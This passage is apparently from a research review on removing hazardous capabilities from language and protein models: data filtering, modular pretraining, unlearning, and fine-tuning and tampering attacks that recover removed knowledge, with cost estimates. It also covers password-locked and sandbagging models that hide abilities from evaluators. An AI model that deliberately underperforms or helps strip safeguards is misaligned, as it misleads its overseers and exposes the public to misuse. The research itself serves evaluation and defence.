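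But all four attacks used the same learning rate and batch size. TAR and RepNoise also looked strong until other researchers changed the settings, and a sweep like TamperBench's might find settings that teach the missing biology faster. O'Brien and colleagues say they tuned the attack as well as they could, but acknowledge that different attacks would probably elicit more from the models.

The result for harmless fine-tuning is easier to trust. The team trained the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the same settings. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change. General text can't bring back knowledge the model never learned, so a company building a study aid from a filtered model runs little risk of undoing the filtering through routine training. But a virology department that fine-tunes the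 model on its own papers would be teaching it the removed subject without meaning any harm.

The team also tried to teach the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the threat-related documents with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed these into the final stage of training. This didn't work, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

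### When the prompt contains the answer

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if a user supplies it. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and had Claude write a question about each that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract but could hardly answer without it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the model's processing of biological text, wherever the text comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. The combination also resisted some other attacks better than either defence alone. But when the team fine-tuned the models first and then supplied the abstracts, every defence failed, including the combinations.

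O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This argument is reasonable when one passage answers the question. It is weaker when the task requires finding dozens of papers, noticing which ones conflict and combining the rest into a plan, as people now ask AI agents with search tools to do. Filtering deliberately leaves intact the general reasoning this requires. Filtering therefore becomes less valuable as models get better at research and more of the relevant material is online.

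### Filtering words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) asked whether a finer filter would work better. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology. Their models were small, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole article on hydroponic farming even if it mentions salmonella only once. Rathi and Radford trained a classifier to judge each token in context, so they could filter out the medical tokens and keep the rest of the document. In one version, they left the medical tokens in the input but did not train the model to predict them. In the other, they replaced those tokens with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering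 documents did.

The largest model trained with medical tokens replaced predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, a 7,000-fold slowdown. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size. On two medical exams, the model with replaced tokens scored near chance. Some of the filtered models' answers to health questions were nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria".

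The seven-thousandfold slowdown applies to training on data without medicine, so an attacker who trains on medical text doesn't face it. Rathi and Radford therefore also fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared these models with one that had undergone unlearning with Li and colleagues' method. At 1.8 billion weights, the model with replaced tokens needed 13 times as much text to recover as the unlearned model, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much.

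That last number casts some doubt on the result in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered documents and reported more than a tenfold advantage. The studies differ in subject, model size, the defence they compared filtering with, and how they attacked the models. Rathi and Radford chose the learning rate that restored each model fastest, which is closer to what a determined adversary would do. The tenfold figure may therefore be partly due to an attack that favoured the filtered models, though nobody has run both tests on the same models.

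Filtering a subject out of the training data might leave a model unable to recognise questions about it well enough to refuse them. In this experiment, the effect depended on the type of filter. After the same refusal training, the model trained on data with replaced tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model was poor at distinguishing medical questions from ordinary requests, and refused many of the ordinary ones too.

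### Protein models and an $80 attack

Biologists also use protein language models, which are trained on protein sequences instead of prose. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which scientists write as a string of letters, and the model learns to fill in letters hidden during training. It can help predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some have removed viral data from the training set as a precaution. The ESM-2 family is by far the most common base for fine-tuned biological models, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*.

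*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tests filtering on ESM-2 models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The researchers, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained the models with and without viral proteins in the data. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and close relatives, 4.8% of the entries, and their narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11%.

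Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, while their loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008. The damage was greater in larger models. Between the smallest and largest models, the score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with laboratory rankings. Scores on non-viral proteins rose by the same amount with and without filtering.

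The loss varied considerably between viruses. Most of it came from retroviruses (the family that includes HIV), which the unfiltered models predicted best. For the influenza family, the largest model's mutation score dropped by only 0.018. On this measure, a developer who wanted to protect against misuse of influenza data would have gained almost nothing from the filter, even though the average loss was fairly large.

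The narrow filter was surprisingly effective for how few entries it removed. In the model with 650 million weights, a broader filter that removed 42 times as many entries did only 1.6 times as much damage to viral prediction.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. Performance recovered at every model size, though prediction of non-viral proteins got slightly worse. The table gives the computation needed to restore performance on one of the hardest virus groups to recover, after the strictest filter. The team converted the largest figure to dollars by assuming that an H100 costs $4 an hour and runs at 34% of its peak speed, and the other two rows use the same rate. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

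| Model size | Computing for full recovery | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| 150 million weights | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million weights | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion weights | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

The ranges are wide because the team tested the models only at intervals during fine-tuning. They also trained each model just once, so the differences between model sizes are less certain than they appear. The scores measure how well the models predict viral proteins, and nobody has yet translated that into a risk of harm. Even with these limitations, the filter would not stop someone who has the data and $80.

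### Does a larger model take more work to restore?

Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a bigger share of their original training data to recover. They note that this contradicts Rathi and Radford, who found the opposite. The disagreement matters because every experiment here used models far smaller than the ones people worry about.

Part of the disagreement may come from the amount of training data against which recovery is measured. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, as developers normally do, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same 315 billion tokens. Suppose one model is ten times larger than another, was trained on ten times as much text, and needs three times as many tokens to recover. As a share of training data, the larger model needs 70% fewer tokens. But each token also takes ten times as much computing in the larger model,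 so the attacker needs thirty times as much computing in total. Both teams could therefore be describing the same behaviour.

The protein result is also less clear for the largest model. It needed between three and six times as much computing to recover as the 650-million-parameter model, but each token took about four times as much computing, so the number of tokens needed may not have grown between those two sizes. It did grow between the 150-million and 650-million-parameter models.

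Either trend is plausible. Larger models learn more from each example, which should make recovery faster, but filtering also leaves them further behind their unfiltered counterparts, so they have more to recover. In the protein models, the second effect was at least as strong as the first. Text models may behave differently, and two studies with such different designs can't settle the question. The total cost of recovery matters more to an attacker's budget than the share, and it will probably rise with size because larger models cost more to train.

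### Computing, data and skill

The number of attack steps in *Deep Ignorance* is more impressive than their cost in dollars. O'Brien and colleagues reported that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, a somewhat newer chip than the H100. Maiwald and colleagues interpret this as the time for all four runs, for a total of 34 chip-hours, or an average of 8.5 per run. They allow about 10 chip-hours for a run of full fine-tuning. At $5 per chip-hour, the longest attack on the filtered models cost about $50, a quarter of the estimate in *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*.

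That works out at half a cent per step. The 500 steps suggested in the TAR paper as a reasonable limit would cost about $2.50, and the tenfold improvement from filtering raises the attacker's cost from less than $5 to $50. Forty full-length attempts, as many as in one TamperBench sweep, would cost $2,000.

Filtering can therefore stop a determined adversary only if they lack the necessary data or skill. The $50 covers neither, and it applies only to someone who already has a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues had one, which its makers share with researchers who apply for access.

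Most of the sequences needed to undo filtering in protein models are in public databases. The same is largely true for Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how other researchers partly restored the missing ability by fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from 110 harmful human viruses. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also reports that fine-tuning can quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases. It adds that some of the useful signal may already be present in the filtered models' activations, where a very simple classifier can detect it.

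It is harder to judge how easily an attacker could replace filtered text. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed documents from a training set but not from the internet, so an attacker could in principle collect many of them again. Choosing the right ones takes some expertise, and a group without a competent biologist might not know what it was missing. A group with one might assemble something useful fairly cheaply, though the most dangerous details may not be published at all.

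Maiwald and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion. In models with 650 million weights, filtering out some viral families had little effect on predictions for others, which suggests that the models had to learn about each family from its own data. If so, restricting access to new data on the most dangerous viruses could protect future models. But fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone recovered much of the lost ability, raising its score on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead.

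AI agents reduce the skill an attacker needs, but they are less able to supply unpublished data. Filtering is therefore most likely to work where the dangerous material is scarce or controlled, and it offers little protection where a public database contains everything the attacker needs.

### What went wrong with gpt-oss

Filtering doesn't always keep a model from learning a subject. OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss with the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had used for GPT-4o, and also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. The company then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which was about as capable in general but hadn't had its biology data cut in the same way. It removed the refusals from both models and tested them on biology. The performance of gpt-oss was "actually not off trend".

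Casper and colleagues count this as a case of ineffective filtering and suggest that results depend on the details of how developers filter. But the comparison mostly tests the halving, because that is the difference OpenAI identifies between the two models. Halving is a very mild intervention, since a fact that would have appeared ten times in the training data still appears five times. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove every relevant document, and even the narrowest protein filter removed all the human-infecting viruses it could identify.

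OpenAI's one consolation was that if less biology data didn't hurt the model, more might not help it much, so attackers may get no quick gains from extra training on biology texts. For anyone assessing a new release, "we filtered the training data" means very little alone. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often don't document how much data they removed or how much computing they used to filter it.

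Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic had more success in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), though much of the harmful capability remained. They used a classifier to remove information about the same four kinds of weapon from the training data, then trained models from scratch. Accuracy above random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, and the models kept their useful abilities.

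### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

A developer who filters the training data but also wants a knowledgeable model, perhaps for vetted scientists, must pay for a second training run. The developer could instead train one model on everything but steer the dangerous knowledge into a part that they can delete before publishing the weights. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this method called GRAM. It builds on earlier work on gradient routing, in which the type of text determines which weights the training program updates.

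GRAM adds a few small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. If $E_1$ is the large core block of a layer and $E_2,\dots,E_N$ are the modules, the layer computes

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. When the model trains on virology, the virology module is on too, and the program always updates it. It updates the rest of the model only some of the time, half the time in the main experiments. The module therefore ends up with most of what is specific to virology. On ordinary text the program occasionally switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without them. Setting $m_i$ to zero afterwards removes the subject.

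Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language, in models of up to 5 billion weights. It came close to filtering at every size and needed one training run instead of five. When they fine-tuned their 800-million-weight models on the removed subjects, GRAM held up about as well as filtering, while an unlearning method lost most of its effect. However, this attack used only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than the attacks on *Deep Ignorance*, and the team expects a larger one to recover at least part of the knowledge.

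GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were poor. The researchers hid the labels on half the training data, so a filter would have let half the dangerous text through. To measure how much dangerous knowledge remained, they compared each model's loss on the forbidden subjects with that of an ordinary model during training. The filtered models matched the ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, and GRAM's matched it at 60%. Once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology too. This could be valuable for internet-scale training data, where no filter catches everything.

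Simpler designs may do nearly as well. Training a core model on filtered data and then adding a LoRA module for each subject performed about the same as GRAM with full labels, but worse when several modules were on together. All of these results are for text prediction, in models that weren't trained to refuse requests or follow instructions. Either kind of training might weaken the separation. Deleting a module also carries a risk that filtering doesn't, because the module still exists somewhere. If it leaked, anyone with the published weights could restore the subject by switching it on, without any training.

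### Knowledge and tendencies

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering can give a model durable protection, while filtering out a niche topic doesn't. A niche topic is probably easier to reconstruct from related material, and an attacker needs less material to teach it to the model.

Filtering works poorly on tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. In some experiments, models trained without toxic text and then given safety training were easier to attack with prompts than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such set of models and found that filtering didn't consistently protect against fine-tuning either. They suspect that how well filtering works depends on how specific the behaviour is. A model can't produce a laboratory protocol if it never saw the few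 documents that contain the precise facts, but it can put together an insult from ordinary words.

The same reasoning suggests that filtering will do little against fraud, harassment or propaganda, where an attacker mainly needs fluent writing and a model that doesn't refuse. It is less clear whether filtering would work against hacking. Hacking depends on specialised knowledge, so filtering might help, but people who defend computer systems need nearly all of the same knowledge. A filter strict enough to hinder attackers might also produce a model that is bad at finding and fixing security flaws.

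## Whether fine-tuning shows that knowledge is absent or only hidden

A filtered model and an unlearned model can both score at chance on WMDP-Bio, the first because it never learned the biology and the second because later training suppressed it. Fine-tuning is the usual way to tell them apart. If a little fine-tuning restores an ability, the model probably already had it. The ability may be absent if fine-tuning doesn't restore it, but the fine-tuning may also have been too weak.

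How much either result means depends on how often the test finds an ability that is there, $s$, and how often it seems to find one that isn't, $f$. If $h$ is the tester's initial probability that the ability is hidden, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{hidden}\mid\text{no recovery}) = \frac{(1-s)\,h}{(1-s)\,h + (1-f)(1-h)}.$$

Suppose that $h$ is 50% and $f$ is 5%. With a strong test that finds 80% of hidden abilities, a failed attack lowers the probability from 50% to 17%. With a weak test that finds 30%, the probability falls only to 42%. A successful attack is good evidence in both cases, raising the probability to 94% with the strong test and 86% with the weak one.

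### Facts that the training could not have taught

If an unlearned model's score recovers after fine-tuning on the forbidden subject, the knowledge may have been hidden, or the training may have taught it again. Counting the steps to recovery doesn't settle which happened without a baseline for how many steps it takes to learn the subject for the first time. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by fine-tuning on some facts and testing on others.

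To test whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it, researchers start with facts that the unlearning was meant to remove and that have little to do with one another, such as the years of major 20th-century events. They fine-tune the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Knowing that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 doesn't help anyone work out the year of an unrelated event. If the model's score on the untrained facts rises, the answers were presumably still in the weights, and the fine-tuning reversed whatever was suppressing them.

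Their definition of removal is strict. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the organisation dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact only if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount one quantity reveals about another. If the true answer had been 1949, the unlearned weights should look no different. Accuracy on the held-out facts is a practical substitute for this quantity.

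Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods, including the one by Li and colleagues, to Llama 3 8B. They trained on 628 facts, tested on 157, tried six learning rates and kept the best. They then calculated

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same attack}}.$$

For knowledge from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that left the model's other abilities nearly intact. Accuracy on the forgotten years stayed recoverable even when Deeb and Roger made the unlearning so strong that it badly damaged the model. RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, also failed this test once they searched more widely for good settings.

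A control experiment ran the attack on a model that had never seen the invented names and birth years used in the test. The model's best score was 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%, so the fine-tuning itself taught it little or nothing about the held-out birth years.

When the team taught the model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them, two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, close to the rate expected from guessing. Recently learned facts seem easier to erase, so an unlearning method can look better on invented facts than on real ones.

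The design doesn't work for skills, because nobody can divide an ability like programming into unrelated halves, and much of what makes an expert dangerous is probably skill of this kind. A method that suppressed each fact in a different part of the model might also pass the test without removing any of them. Deeb and Roger tried to imitate this by suppressing some birthdays while preserving others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, but the attack brought it back to 83%.

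### False alarms

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many tests exaggerate how much knowledge survives unlearning. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on multiple-choice questions about the fictitious authors in TOFU, a test dataset released after the model. Its accuracy also improved on questions about other fictitious authors, whom it had never encountered, so some pattern in the questions must have given the answers away.

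A control like the one with the birthdays would reveal this mistake, but it is much harder to run for real facts because it needs a comparable model that never learned them. Filtered models such as those from *Deep Ignorance* could serve as that comparison.

The result also depends on how answers are scored. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning restored an unlearned model's WMDP-Bio accuracy when they scored it on which letter, A to D, it gave the highest probability. The recovery was weaker when they compared the probabilities of the answers' actual wording, particularly for one of the two unlearning methods. Some of the recovery may therefore have come from restoring the model's ability to pick letters.

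This criticism doesn't show that unlearning removes knowledge, though. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training on five harmless biology examples raised an unlearned model's score on WMDP-Bio from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it scored before unlearning. Five texts can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers limit how much information an attack could add to the model, and report the limit.

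Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure that information. For $n$ training examples, they add up how much worse the model predicted each one, just before training on it, than the finished model predicts new examples:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\big].$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Take two hypothetical models that both start with a loss of 2 bits per example and end at 0.2. One drops to 0.2 after five examples, for a total of 9 bits. The other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, for a total of about 900. Their accuracy before and after is the same, but the first model evidently needed much less information from the training data. So far the paper supports the measure with theory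 and toy models. The measured value also depends on the training settings.

### The same answers from different weights

A model's answers alone can't show that knowledge is gone, even if they match those of a model that never had it. Lee, Foote and colleagues showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) with small models of 100 million weights. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model.

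They also trained a randomly initialized model to copy the same predictions. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the difference must have come from something left in the old weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers a clue to what happens during recovery. After the researchers erased one concept from a network and fine-tuned it on unrelated concepts, the weights consistently moved along the line of the original erasure, which random drift would not explain.

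### Models built to conceal an ability

To find out how often fine-tuning misses a hidden ability, researchers need models that they know have one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the full ability by fine-tuning without the password, and used the password to measure how much ability was hidden.

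Fine-tuning usually recovered the hidden ability with very little data. In tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single good solution was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one field often unlocked others, even when each field had its own password.

The failures are more relevant to dangerous subjects, because a team testing for weapons expertise may have neither good examples nor a safe way to check the answers. When the example solutions came from a weaker model, the locked models improved but often stopped well short of what they could do. Examples from a field that had never been locked didn't help much. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried using no examples and rewarding correct answers instead, which worked only if the model's first attempts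 were right often enough to learn from.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that a model can retain knowledge that a fine-tuning attack fails to recover. After one unlearning method, further training on texts about the same topic recovered none of the forgotten keywords, even after many steps, while training on texts with a similar sentence structure recovered them within a few steps. A tester who had tried only the texts on the same topic, which seem the more sensible choice, would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

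In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did worse on tests than they could, unless they received a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd behaviors meant to arouse suspicion. A second team tried to identify the sandbaggers. It classified one of the five models correctly without fine-tuning and two with it, both below the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

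Fine-tuning did better than that score suggests. Training on one correct demonstration of the task brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers. The second team missed one of them because that model underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises, which the team ran out of time to train on. Training on other tasks didn't expose it. Training the models to stop refusing requests exposed neither. Taylor and colleagues note that this had worked in earlier studies, including one by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues in 2025, but that those studies often used training data much closer to the test.

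The contest also produced false alarms. One honest model gained 10 points on a science test after a single demonstration. Most of the models became nearly unbeatable at tic-tac-toe because the computer opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning game. Training raised the score of the model that concealed its hacking ability by 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain from training did not come from the ability it had been trained to conceal.

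These results are encouraging for testers who have good examples of the exact task, but models made to sandbag for an experiment may be unusually easy to unlock. In a toy experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of their training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. The study also did not test models whose developer had both hidden an ability and hardened the model against fine-tuning.

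### Eight unlearning methods and eleven attacks

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) made the broadest comparison of fine-tuning with other ways of recovering knowledge. The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions of each at different stages, and added the TAR model released by its inventors, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each model with five prompt-based methods and six kinds of tampering, including harmful and harmless fine-tuning, pruning (deleting the least important weights) and small disturbances to the model's activations.

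They rated each method with an unlearning score, which subtracts the loss of general ability from the loss of hazardous knowledge:

$$S = \frac{\text{drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy} - \text{drop in general ability}}{\text{original WMDP-Bio accuracy} - \text{accuracy from guessing}}.$$

A perfect method would score 1. TAR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 42 points but also general ability by 38, so it scored 0.09. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for the best version of each method.

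| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |
| RMU (Li and colleagues) | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
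| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

Someone who tested circuit breaking only with prompts would have concluded that the model had lost its biology knowledge, but tampering recovered nearly all of it. TAR was the only method to resist most of the fine-tuning attacks, though the model trained with it could barely hold a conversation.

Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the unlearning, although they also list runs of 25 and 50 steps. Their most informative attack, a single step on 64 passages from harmless biology papers, raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step on harmless text could hardly have taught a model that much hazardous biology, so the knowledge must have been there already.

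Newer unlearning methods may slow the recovery of knowledge without preventing it. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compared several methods after each had brought model accuracy on WMDP to about 40%. Models treated with the paper's own method, LOCUS, generally recovered more slowly under strong attacks, but their accuracy still rose substantially with more training.

### How far one attack predicts another

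Che and colleagues compared the 65 models' vulnerability to the eleven attacks using principal component analysis, which looks for a few combined measures that capture most of the differences in a larger set. Three measures accounted for 89% of the variation. If the attacks exploited unrelated weaknesses, describing a model's vulnerability would take eleven. The attacks therefore seem to work partly through the same weaknesses, which would explain why a model's vulnerability to one attack can help predict its vulnerability to another.

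However, the models were also very similar. All came from the same original model, and 64 of them were snapshots from eight training runs. A more varied collection might need more than three measures. The success rates of the prompt attacks were closely correlated with each other, but the results of fine-tuning on biology texts were somewhat less correlated with those of the other attacks.

Che and colleagues then asked whether tampering could predict prompt attacks that a tester hadn't tried. Milder tampering, such as pruning and harmless fine-tuning, tended to succeed on the same models as the prompts did. Fine-tuning on biology texts was better as a cautious estimate of the worst case. Casper reported that it did at least as well as the best prompt attack on all but one of the 65 models. It also did at least as well on 60 of the models as a private prompt attack by the UK AI Security Institute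 that most of the team couldn't access.

Adding tampering results to prompt results only modestly improved predictions of the worst prompt attack. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes rose from 0.77 to 0.83. The predictions also carried over poorly to a different biology test. A tester can therefore use fine-tuning to learn something about unknown prompts, but much less about unknown tasks.

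### Why fine-tuning tests are useful for closed models

Fine-tuning can be a useful test even for a closed model, whose users can't change its weights. If fine-tuning can't bring out a dangerous ability, a clever prompt probably won't either. Developers can't try every prompt that users might think of, and the worst answer found so far shows only that the model is at least that dangerous. Che and colleagues compare fine-tuning to testing a building with loads well above those engineers expect.

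Testing by fine-tuning also takes fairly little compute. The automated prompt searches in the study needed hundreds or thousands of passes through the model, while the fine-tuning attacks took at most a few dozen steps. Casper suggests that resistance to brief fine-tuning could be the basis of a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release) for a closed model. The test also accounts for the possibility that someone steals the weights, and it may expose a model that underperforms on purpose.

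Most unlearned models fail under fine-tuning, but a company may still be able to offer such a model safely if it keeps the weights private and blocks suspicious requests. Test results also depend on the quality of the training examples. Greenblatt and colleagues criticise Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for using demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, since examples from a weaker model often failed to bring out everything a stronger one could do.

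### Resistance without removal

Fine-tuning is an unreliable test for hidden knowledge when a developer has designed the model to make fine-tuning fail. The SpecDef lock, for example, could make every training run diverge. It removed no knowledge, but a tester who saw only the locked model could easily have concluded from the failed runs that the model's biology knowledge was gone.

Two 2026 papers, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* and Kuo, Smith and Yadav's *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, reported that models hardened against fine-tuning still complied with many harmful requests after attacks that involved no training. Fine-tuning therefore can't be assumed to be the harshest test of such models.

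Fine-tuning resistance is therefore only part of tamper resistance. The recovery cost is the price of the cheapest successful attack, and fine-tuning is only one of the attacks available, so

$$R_{\text{all tampering}} \le R_{\text{fine-tuning}}.$$

If removing a safeguard by fine-tuning costs $10,000 but another method removes it for $5, the model's tamper resistance is only $5, and measuring the cost of fine-tuning more precisely wouldn't change that.

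## What happens to models after release: accidental loss and ready-made copies

Most people who fine-tune an open-weight model do so for tasks such as answering customers' questions or writing code. They aren't trying to remove its safeguards, but some damage them by accident.

### Harmless data

Qi and colleagues measured this in 2023 with three ordinary training datasets. Alpaca and Dolly consist of instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct is used to train models to discuss images. The team trained each model for one epoch, using the officially recommended settings for Llama-2, and then gave it 330 harmful requests. The table shows the share of answers that received the worst rating before and after training.

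| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Ten harmful examples had done far more damage to the same two models. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the accidental loss worse. The team suggested that a model may forget some of its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may weaken its refusals.

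More recent experiments use data closer to what a business would have. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes models with up to eight billion weights that researchers fine-tuned on 5,000 real pairs of messages from booking support. On average, the models strongly refused 42.6% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench before fine-tuning and less than 10% afterwards. The loss was greatest when the messages still contained personal information. A toxicity filter on the data would not have helped, because harmless examples contain nothing for it to detect, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out.

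The results for medical models are less uniform. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, found that two medical models scored lower on safety than the Qwen3 models they came from. The score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the model with eight billion weights and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the one with 32 billion. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning made one family of models consistently safer and three others less safe, while in a fifth the effect depended on the size of the model.

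Different safety tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* covers 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and many of them improved on one safety test while getting worse on another. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up could also change the result. Harmless fine-tuning often lowers safety, as Hossain and colleagues also found with text from books, but a company can't use these averages to predict how fine-tuning will affect its own model.

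### Fine-tuned models that strangers have published

Many organisations download a model that somebody else has adapted instead of fine-tuning one themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared a dozen such models, descended from Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, with the original chat models. The 15 public tests covered harmful requests, help with hacking, needless refusals and general ability. The table shows some of the changes in percentage points, where a negative number means a worse result. Function calling is the ability to operate other software.

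| Published model | Safety on harmful requests | Willingness to answer harmless ones | General ability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, function calling | −1.1 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Llama, programming | −3.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Llama, refusals deliberately removed | −1.9 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| Qwen, programming | −13.5 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Qwen, function calling | +18.5 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

The Qwen function-calling model became much safer by this measure, but it also refused far more harmless requests, so it probably got no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The eight Llama models lost an average of 4.9 points of safety. One of them was the original base model, which had never had the chat model's safety training. Excluding it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. The Qwen models showed no average loss. Han and Takahashi chose very small, well-documented models, some of them deliberately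 unsafe, so these averages don't describe published models as a whole.

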